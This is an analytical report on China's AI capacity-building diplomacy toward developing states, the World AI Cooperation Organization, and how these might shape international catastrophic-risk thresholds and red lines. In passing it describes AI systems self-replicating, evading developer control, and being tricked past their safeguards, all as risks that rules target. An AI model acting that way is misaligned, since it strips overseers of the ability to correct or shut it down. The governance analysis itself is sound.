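# China's AI diplomacy toward developing states and its effect on catastrophic risk limits

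## What catastrophic thresholds are and how a coalition can move them

Since 2023 China has courted developing countries by offering them AI training, technology and a role in writing international rules. In July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Over the same period, some of China's best-known scientists have joined Western colleagues in calling for hard limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities. How these two efforts affect the rules that governments may one day agree on for the most powerful AI systems depends a good deal on what "limit" means.

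### Thresholds and red lines

A catastrophic threshold is a stated level of AI capability, behaviour or risk at which mass harm becomes possible and somebody has to act. The most familiar example concerns biological weapons. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The equivalent tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is similar, but also requires the help to go meaningfully beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021.

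To set and apply a threshold, a company describes how a model might contribute to a disaster, identifies the abilities the model would need, tests for them, and ties safeguards to the results. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model then still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring, and continued development under the new controls.

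The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds based on capability, outcomes, or the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to count in advance but is a crude guide to danger. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), capability is easier to measure than risk itself and tracks risk better than computing power does. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds.

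There is no agreed level of harm at which a risk becomes "catastrophic." The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York share a statutory definition, which starts at roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage and excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Anthropic uses the word in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A government that promises to prevent "catastrophic risk" therefore commits to very little until the term is tied to a number or a specific AI capability.

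A red line is a limit that AI systems or their developers must never cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal with more than 300 prominent signatories, distinguishes bans on uses, such as handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine, from bans on behaviours, meaning what the system itself can do. Self-replication is the standard example of a behaviour to ban. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in 2024, rules out AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may usually continue after improving its safeguards, so a threshold is a red line only if the sole permitted response to crossing it is to stop.

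The underlying concern about self-replication is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. California and New York define catastrophic risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Thresholds for this danger are less settled than those for weapons. OpenAI has written tiers for it based on a model's autonomy and ability to deceive, but describes them as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

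### Five senses of "stricter"

Limits can vary in strictness on at least five scales, and a rule can become stricter on one while becoming looser on another.

1. Which risks the rule covers. All the American state bills that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, examines cover three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most add loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes on to societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.
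2. How low the trigger sits. The EU's heaviest duties begin when a developer spends 10^25 arithmetic operations on training a model. California's begin at ten times that. With capabilities, a rule that applies once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen has a lower trigger than one that waits until the model can help an expert invent a new one.
3. At which stage it applies: training, release or use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" needs them already during development. Governments tend to step in later. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that bans on what people do with a system outnumber bans on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so that enforcement waits for harm.
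4. What must follow when a model crosses the line. The developer may have to publish an assessment, add safeguards, hold back the release or stop development altogether. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by an American group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting release in nine of them and for halting development in eight.
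5. Whether the rule is binding, and whether anyone checks. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a fine in California of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain. But legislators in both California and New York removed a requirement for outside evaluation before their bills became law. Illinois kept one.

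California's two attempts at a law show that a limit can become stricter in some ways and looser in others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed its successor, S.B. 53, which is now in force. According to CSIS, S.B. 53 added loss of control to the list of risks, which made it stricter, but dropped the duty to fully shut down a model that exceeded certain risk levels, which made it looser. The thresholds for catastrophe also moved in both directions. Legislators cut the death toll from 100 to 50 in the final text of S.B. 53, while the damage threshold was $1 billion, compared with $500 million in S.B. 1047.

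A coalition of states could produce the same mixture. Suppose its members agreed to ban self-replicating AI outright but let each government judge its own companies, without inspectors. The agreement would help on the first count and possibly the fourth, but do almost nothing on the fifth.

### Who sets thresholds now

Catastrophic thresholds are mostly set by the companies that build the models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. None of the twelve is Chinese. Nine are American or American-owned, and the others are Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

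A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if its models reached the next level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company in a race, but it is also the standard argument for international limits, since it applies to countries as well as firms.

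Legislators have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties, but they mostly leave the choice of thresholds to developers. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds, publish them and keep to them. It covers about five to eight firms according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, but only OpenAI and xAI according to CSIS, which used May 2026 estimates of training computation. New York amended its own law in March 2026 to match California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes, and the New York law takes effect at the start of 2027. The EU's code requires more, since signatories must set measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify. The European Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026.

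### Why other states want a say

Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, but the risks extend to every country. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as well as Japan, Britain and the EU. Each has to govern models made by foreign companies "it cannot license or tax". Their rules so far are weak. Only 22 percent of the provisions the study recorded are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the twenty legally requires a developer to evaluate its model.

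Analysts dispute how much such states can achieve. Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that other states would do better to govern how people use AI within their own borders. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test his case, accept that these states cannot write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories when they act alone. But they point out that such states also have influence through large markets, rules that neighbours copy, and seats in the negotiations that shape international norms. States can pool this influence by forming coalitions. CSIS found developing countries' voices "conspicuously absent" from the exchanges among American, European and corporate rule-writers that produced the present frameworks.

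Many of these governments also care more about getting a share of AI's benefits than about safety. Much of the diplomacy about AI in the developing world is therefore about capacity building, which means help with skills, computing, data, infrastructure and institutions so that a country can use AI and govern it. The gaps are basic. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, and that 37 percent do in Africa, against a world average of 67 percent. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. A ministry without engineers or computing power can neither build a frontier model nor test someone else's, so it has to rely on others to tell it whether a model has crossed a threshold. Capacity building therefore affects limits too, if only indirectly.

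### The Global South and the G77

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and there is no official list of them. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which covers much the same places. China counts itself among these countries, though others dispute this. In AI, at least, its position is plainly different from theirs. Okolo and Raji treat China as the notable exception to the West's hold on computing power, data and expertise.

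Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 (G77) in Geneva in June 1964, at the end of the first United Nations conference on trade and development, to negotiate jointly on economic questions. It has since grown to 134 members but kept its name, and it describes itself as the largest intergovernmental organization of developing countries in the UN. A chair speaks for the whole group, and the position rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. China's place in the group is ambiguous. The G77 counts 133 member states "plus China", while China gives the group money and political support but does not regard itself as a member. Joint declarations therefore go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China".

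China values the G77's support partly for its votes. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and the G77's members make up about two-thirds of the 193 states there, so a text that both the group and China support starts with a majority. The group's agreement also lets China present its proposals as the wishes of the developing world rather than of one great power. But the G77's members, which include India and Singapore as well as some of the world's poorest countries, want different things from AI. A General Assembly majority also does not give anyone control over training runs in California or Hangzhou.

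China's courtship of developing states, combined with its scientists' support for red lines, could move an international coalition towards stricter catastrophic limits, towards looser ones, or neither. The answer may well depend on what "stricter" means, since an agreement that covers more risks could still leave developers as free as before.

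## What China has offered developing states since 2023

China has set out its offer to developing countries in a series of documents, from a statement of principles in October 2023 to the latest, the July 2026 treaty for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Over that period, the promises of training and technology became more specific, while the language about dangerous AI changed much less. Every document includes some call for AI to be safe, but none specifies a capability that developers must not build.

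### Principles, October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The short statement offered developing countries no money or training places, but it endorsed an equal right to develop and use AI for every state, whatever its size, strength or social system, and a greater voice for poorer states in governing it. Two of the Initiative's principles, respect for national sovereignty and the treatment of AI as a global public good, laid the groundwork for WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has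 also called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

This text already contains most of the safety vocabulary in later Chinese documents. China called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", for tiered management of AI, and for developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Tiers imply heavier duties for more dangerous systems, so they could one day become thresholds. But China did not define the levels, name anyone to do the testing, or describe what a developer must do on reaching the top tier, so a government could endorse the whole text without placing any limits on its companies.

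The Initiative was blunter about trade, opposing exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and barriers raised through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The obvious target was the controls the United States had placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier. Whatever Washington's reasons for them, those controls also matter for limits on catastrophic risk because they restrict who can train the largest models. A country that accepts the whole Initiative therefore supports human control as a principle but opposes one of the few tools any government has used to slow another country's frontier AI development.

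### Two UN initiatives and a training plan, 2024

China next took capacity building to the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolution 78/311 by consensus on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. In the non-binding resolution, which covers only non-military AI, the Assembly asked governments and international bodies to help developing countries with AI skills, infrastructure and policy. On risk, it called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase the United States had used in its own resolution that March.

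The Assembly softened the objection to technology barriers. The United States was unlikely to let through a text that denounced coercive measures, so the Assembly called instead for an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment. WAICO's aims used very similar words two years later. Many governments that would not sign a condemnation of American export controls will sign this milder wording, and China can still cite it against the controls.

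Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, followed in September 2024 with the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan included ten training and seminar programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025; the earlier documents had given no number. It also covered digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, public literacy and data. China said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and it supported a common framework for assessing risks under the UN. Such a framework would help states agree on limits, since they cannot agree on a threshold until they agree on how to measure the risk. China did not say who would write the framework or by when.

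In December 2024 China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in New York as co-chairs. Groups of friends are caucuses of UN missions. They have no formal powers, but they let a sponsor gather sympathetic governments before a negotiation starts. Zambia later became one of WAICO's first signatories.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mainly Eurasian security bloc, has since welcomed both the plan and the Group of Friends in a leaders' declaration, which appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. All nine member states listed in the declaration have also signed the WAICO agreement. India belongs to the bloc but is not listed in the declaration.

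### The thirteen points of July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, is the fullest account of what China wants other countries to do. Xinhua's text, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has thirteen points, most of them about growth. China asks for clean power, networks and data centres, with particular support for the Global South. It wants public services such as health care and education to adopt AI first. It also wants capacity building to have "a prominent position" on the global agenda, and encourages leading AI countries to provide joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. China does not say in the plan how much of this it would pay for.

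Point 10 covers safety. (The English text mostly uses "security", but the Chinese word, *anquan*, means both.) China proposes exploring "classified and hierarchical management", the same tiering as in 2023, translated differently, and establishing "an artificial intelligence risk testing and assessment system". It also says that governments should share information about threats and prepare emergency responses, and that developers should make their systems more transparent and easier to interpret.

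This is more machinery than China offered in 2023, but the thirteen points omit the commitment that AI must always remain under human control. The nearest phrase is "security and controllability", one of six guiding principles. The omission is little evidence of a change in position, because Xi returned to the fuller wording a year later in his speech at the 2026 conference.

In point 12, China lists "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment" among the forms of help for developing countries. This could matter more for thresholds than the general language of point 10. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of tests done in another, so a ministry with no engineers of its own could rely on a foreign assessment of a foreign model. China does not specify what the assessments would cover. They would be a real gain if they tested for catastrophic capabilities, but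 if they covered only data protection and content, the ministry would learn nothing about the dangers that thresholds are meant to address.

In point 2 of the plan, China aims to "reduce and eliminate technical barriers". It also promotes open-source software throughout the plan, but in point 5 it asks for the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technical resources.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described a body that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability for the Global South, and offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In mid-June 2026, a month before the signing, officials were still stepping up preparations,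 according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The documents compare as follows.

| Document | Main offer to developing states | Wording closest to severe risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Equal right to develop AI, a larger voice in governing it | AI "always remains under human control"; testing "based on AI risk levels" | Chinese statement |
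| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | International help with skills, infrastructure and policy | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Non-binding resolution |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, September 2024 | Ten training programmes by the end of 2025 | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | Chinese statement |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, datasets, training | "risk testing and assessment system"; "classified and hierarchical management" | Non-binding appeal |
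| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Membership, capacity building, a platform matching needs with suppliers | Members address AI risks collectively | Treaty, awaiting ratifications |

### How WAICO works

Wang Yi signed the Agreement on the Establishment of WAICO for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Several other governments sent senior officials, including the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

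Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the Agreement article by article. Article 2 contains four aims. Members are to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to cooperate in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", to narrow the AI divide, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Article 3 lists the organization's functions:

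- running a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- cooperating on capacity building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- cooperating on research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's own process;
- working with other international organizations.

SESEC condenses these into three priorities: capacity building, the matching platform and support for the UN. Reducing severe risk is not one of them. The platform is probably the most novel and most commercial part. A member would state a need, such as software for its hospitals or farms, and companies or institutes from another member would offer to meet it. Most suppliers would presumably be Chinese, because China has by far the largest AI industry in the organization.

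WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Its annual plenary session elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", though the chair's powers will depend on rules of procedure that the Council has not yet written.

The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members to make decisions. It first tries for consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With the original 29 signatories as members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of those could carry a vote. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members the numbers would be 26 and 18, so slightly less than half the members could decide for all of them. Magliveras mentions no veto or weighted vote for China. China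 would have to gain influence in other ways, such as hosting the headquarters, supplying the technology and paying for projects.

Article 10 opens membership to every state and sets no criteria, although the Council must approve each application. A government can join without adopting any safety rule or other AI law. SESEC notes that the Council may also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization, which would let a cautious government watch before joining. A member that leaves must give at least a year's written notice and still owes any unpaid contributions.

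Members pay annual contributions on a scale modeled on the Universal Postal Union's. The Union, a UN agency, sorts countries into ten contribution classes and has a separate one for the poorest. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organization's purposes. These safeguards would still allow an AI developer to help fund a body that discusses rules for AI developers.

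### Whether the Agreement gives WAICO power over limits

Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to set a catastrophic-risk threshold, license a model, inspect a laboratory or penalize a member. The closest function in the Agreement is aligning "governance rules and technical standards". This allows members to harmonize existing rules or agree on new ones, but it does not oblige any of them to have a rule about dangerous capabilities.

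Magliveras goes further, suggesting that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without another treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. This is speculation, and he cites no article that makes the Council's decisions on AI rules binding on members. A more modest option seems to be for the Council to set up a working group on frontier risk under its existing powers. The group could draft common tests or a list of red lines for members to adopt at home.

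Even then, WAICO could not set limits on military uses, because Article 3 confines it to the civilian domain. Its remit would not cover a ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as its example of a forbidden use.

That week's more specific language on severe risk came in a weaker document, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, which is the host's summary of the meeting and which the attending governments did not sign. In the text published by Jiemian, the Chinese chair asked leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", equip large models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. The chair also restored the wording on human control and tiered management. The statement's paragraph on WAICO's purpose is about helping the Global South accelerate AI development and does not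 mention risk. In his own speech at the conference, Xi mentioned measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not attach them to WAICO either.

### Who has joined

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. By 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 but did not name the newest, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report in Chinese.

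SESEC lists the first 37 by region, counting Russia under Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
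| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that these 37 cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though China itself accounts for a large part of both. WAICO's share of the world's governments is much smaller. Fewer than a third of the G77's members have signed, so it cannot yet claim to represent the bloc that votes with China at the UN. But it does include some states with influence of their own, such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, which makes it harder to dismiss as a club of China's dependants.

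India is the most notable absentee among developing countries. Ludovika's *WAICO emerges* (2026), a commentary from a Hungarian university, suggests that Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European-style regulation kept it out. Both explanations are guesses, and the commentary includes no statement from the Indian government. Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand are also missing from the list. Thailand's absence is odd because its prime minister attended the Shanghai conference.

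No EU member has joined WAICO, and neither have the United States, Britain, Japan or South Korea. China is therefore the only member that is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Any limit the members agreed on would apply to China's frontier developers and, for now, to hardly any others.

UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table". Ludovika notes that he did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

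### What WAICO has done since July

WAICO has done very little so far, and legally it may not exist yet. The Agreement enters into force only after three ratifications, though Chinese officials describe the organization as already established and call its signatories founding members. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the Agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so. No other ratification appears to have followed by early December.

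In August, SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. The spokesman's remarks in November suggest that this work is unfinished. He spoke of the preparatory process and of moving the organization toward practical operation, with a focus on cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. He did not announce a secretary-general, a budget or a first project, and he did not mention safety testing.

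The low threshold for entry into force means that WAICO can start with only three members, once any two other signatories ratify. Two members would then make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote could carry a decision, though only if the other member present abstained. His wider worry is sound. A body that starts with so few members would look like a Chinese programme that a few other states had joined, and other governments might wait to see whether it grows.

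Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Central European think tank, doubts that WAICO adds much for now. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she calls it an "institutionalized container" for AI work that China was already doing with individual countries. She wrote that in August, and nothing WAICO has done since contradicts her. WAICO can still be useful to China because it gives scattered projects a common name and their recipients a regular meeting.

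### Training places, regional centres and weather warnings

China's most concrete promises are outside the Agreement. Xi (2026) made three of them in Shanghai on 17 July, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. It will develop AI application centres with six regional bodies: the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, and BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

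These pledges are China's, not WAICO's, and Xi did not make them conditional on joining. India could in principle benefit from a BRICS centre without becoming a WAICO member. That makes the offer more generous, but it also gives states less reason to join.

The training figure comes to only 1,000 places a year, or about seven or eight for each G77 member. Xi counted "opportunities" in both training and seminars, so a short seminar may count the same as a long course. A thousand officials a year could still make a difference in ministries where only a few people work on AI. What they learn will matter at least as much as how many attend, and Xi did not describe a curriculum. A course on using AI in farming would not help a country judge catastrophic risk, but a course on testing models might, and it would also familiarize officials with Chinese testing methods.

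There is little evidence that China has delivered what it promised. It ran workshops under its earlier programme, starting in Shanghai in September 2024, but it is hard to find a public count of the people trained or an outside evaluation of what they learned or did afterwards. In his speech, Xi listed the 2024 plan among China's contributions but did not say whether the ten promised programmes had taken place. Blablová noted in August that it remained to be seen whether the new pledges would lead to concrete projects. The five-year period has barely begun, so the lack of results proves little.

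The regional centres are the hardest of the three promises to assess, because Xi gave no sites, budgets or opening dates. He called them centres for AI "application", which suggests that they will promote the use of AI in industry and public services. The weather system is easier to check, because outsiders can count the countries that run it. It may also be the most immediately valuable, since timely flood warnings save lives regardless of what happens in the negotiations over frontier models.

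## Three views of where the offer leads

Hardly anyone has made a complete argument that China's offer to developing countries will lead to stricter limits on catastrophic risk, looser limits or no change. The analysts who come closest were mostly writing about related subjects, such as Chinese regulation, human rights or the market for AI models. Named people have defended some steps in each argument, but the last step, from what China does to what a coalition of states would do, is always an inference.

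### The case for stricter limits

1. Chinese scientists who warn about catastrophic risk have standing with the state.
2. Beijing gains by showing that it shares other countries' concern about that risk.
3. Developing states would suffer from an AI disaster that they had no part in causing.
4. China already presents safety and access to AI as one package, so it can appeal to those states on both.
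5. A China-led bloc could therefore press for limits that Washington resists.

The clearest sign of the scientists' standing is the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Western governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called its creation "a significant victory" for a group of Chinese policy thinkers who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks, but left open how much influence it would have in China. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety organization with offices in Beijing and Singapore, also works close to official institutions. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he advises the World AI Conference on governance and serves as an expert for a national think tank. These roles give him a good view of Chinese policy but may also give him a reason to describe it favorably.

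Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, explains why Beijing might want to be seen to care about AI safety. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July 2026 speech, she argues that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she argues, China must engage with other countries' worries if it wants to claim global leadership. She cites as an example the people who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and asked the UN for binding thresholds. She thinks the incentive is strongest in markets where the choice between Chinese and American AI could affect the wider competition.

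Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow, and she notes that China still asks little of the companies that build foundation models. Her argument is also weaker if the buyers of Chinese AI in Jakarta or Nairobi do not ask about catastrophic risk, because Beijing then has less to gain by addressing it.

In a 2025 Time article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse wrote that for Chinese leaders "safety isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite". He quoted Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that a driver who cannot control the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. On this account, China wants control over AI so that it can develop the technology faster, and would want it whatever foreigners thought.

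MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects a dozen or so official Chinese statements in the same spirit. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. In one statement, from 2023, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI chose the statements to show willingness to coordinate, so they are weak evidence of how typical such language is. None of them commits China to a specific threshold.

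No analyst states the premise about developing countries outright. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, including Tse, come nearest to supporting it in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They ask whether AI safety can usefully be treated as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The climate comparison suggests how the premise might work. Small island states emit very little carbon but have pressed for stricter temperature targets because they suffer from what others emit. Countries without frontier laboratories could reason the same way about AI, particularly if their defences are weak. Tse told Sixth Tone that many experts in Shanghai feared threats were developing faster than society's defences (*At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*).

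Chinese leaders have called for both AI safety and wider access to AI in the same speeches. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that at Davos in January 2025, Ding made his remark about brakes, asked for the UN to play a central role in AI as it had with nuclear and biological governance, and said that AI must not become a "game for the rich". In Shanghai that July, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI and reaffirmed China's support for capacity building in the Global South. These speeches show that leaders can promote both goals together, but it is less clear whether they could pursue both in one negotiation, where a state may have to give up some of one to get the other.

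US resistance is the best-documented part of the last step. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts how the United States spoke out at a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025. A bloc with most of the votes in the General Assembly could in principle adopt a text on red lines over American objections.

But neither Lu nor Tse predicts that. Lu hopes the shift in Beijing will help the talks between China and the United States, and calls safety one of the few areas where the two countries' interests begin to overlap. In his article, Tse also regrets the lack of such talks. If they are right, stricter limits might come from an agreement with Washington rather than from a coalition against it. Tse came nearest to the coalition argument in July 2026, when he told Sixth Tone that China "is positioning itself as an architect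 of multilateral AI governance", though China could use that role to design lax rules as well as strict ones.

A more modest version of the case concerns tests and leaves red lines aside. Veronika Blablová points out in CEIAS that some leading Chinese models are easier than comparable Western ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. She argues that if WAICO encouraged more rigorous testing, it could make AI safer as Chinese models spread. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, found some appetite at the Shanghai conference for common tests, which would be a step towards agreed thresholds. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) records that several people there raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

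### The case for looser limits

1. China offers developing states access to AI and respect for their sovereignty.
2. To governments that want access, strict limits look like a way for rich countries to deny them technology.
3. When Beijing talks about AI "safety", it largely means control over information.
4. Countries that build on Chinese models acquire an interest in China's continuing to release them.
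5. The bloc would therefore resist limits on the development and release of powerful AI.

China's state media openly present sovereignty as part of the offer. A commentary by the state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), put capacity building, infrastructure and "non-interference" at the core of WAICO's mission. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that China's internet regulator included a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in its July 2026 initiative on AI agents.

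Non-interference matters for catastrophic risk limits mainly because it conflicts with verification. Inspecting a training run in another country is interference in the ordinary sense of the word, so a bloc that took the principle seriously could agree to a ban but could not verify compliance.

Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University and a consultant to the UN Development Programme, makes the fullest argument about sovereignty. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants other countries' rules to mirror its own. For years China sought influence by exporting equipment and the technical standards that came with it. Now, he says, it is also trying to rewrite international norms through the UN and informal groups around it. He calls these efforts "two sides of the same coin" because the technology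 increases China's power and the diplomacy makes its approach to government respectable.

Basu published this in May 2026, two months before governments signed the WAICO agreement, so he had to guess how the organization would work. He worries that Chinese language models will censor talk of protest wherever they run and that liberal norms will lose ground in the UN, but he does not discuss thresholds for biological weapons or loss of control. State control could even help strict limits, because a government that already tells companies what they may publish has some of the tools it needs to stop the release of a dangerous model.

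The premise about technology denial draws on Xi's speech in Shanghai, where he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, called this a brazen attack on American restrictions. Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin that the restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power have less for testing and are more likely to cut corners.

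From there, a government could easily come to treat any limit on advanced AI as a restriction on latecomers. American companies wrote most of the existing catastrophic thresholds, and a government that cannot buy the best chips may not see much difference between a safety rule and an export control. In its commentary, ASPI makes a different argument, about influence and values. It warns that China will export norms that disregard human rights, and urges democracies to strengthen AI governance before China writes the rules. Someone could agree with all of this and still think China would support a ban on AI that helps people make pathogens.

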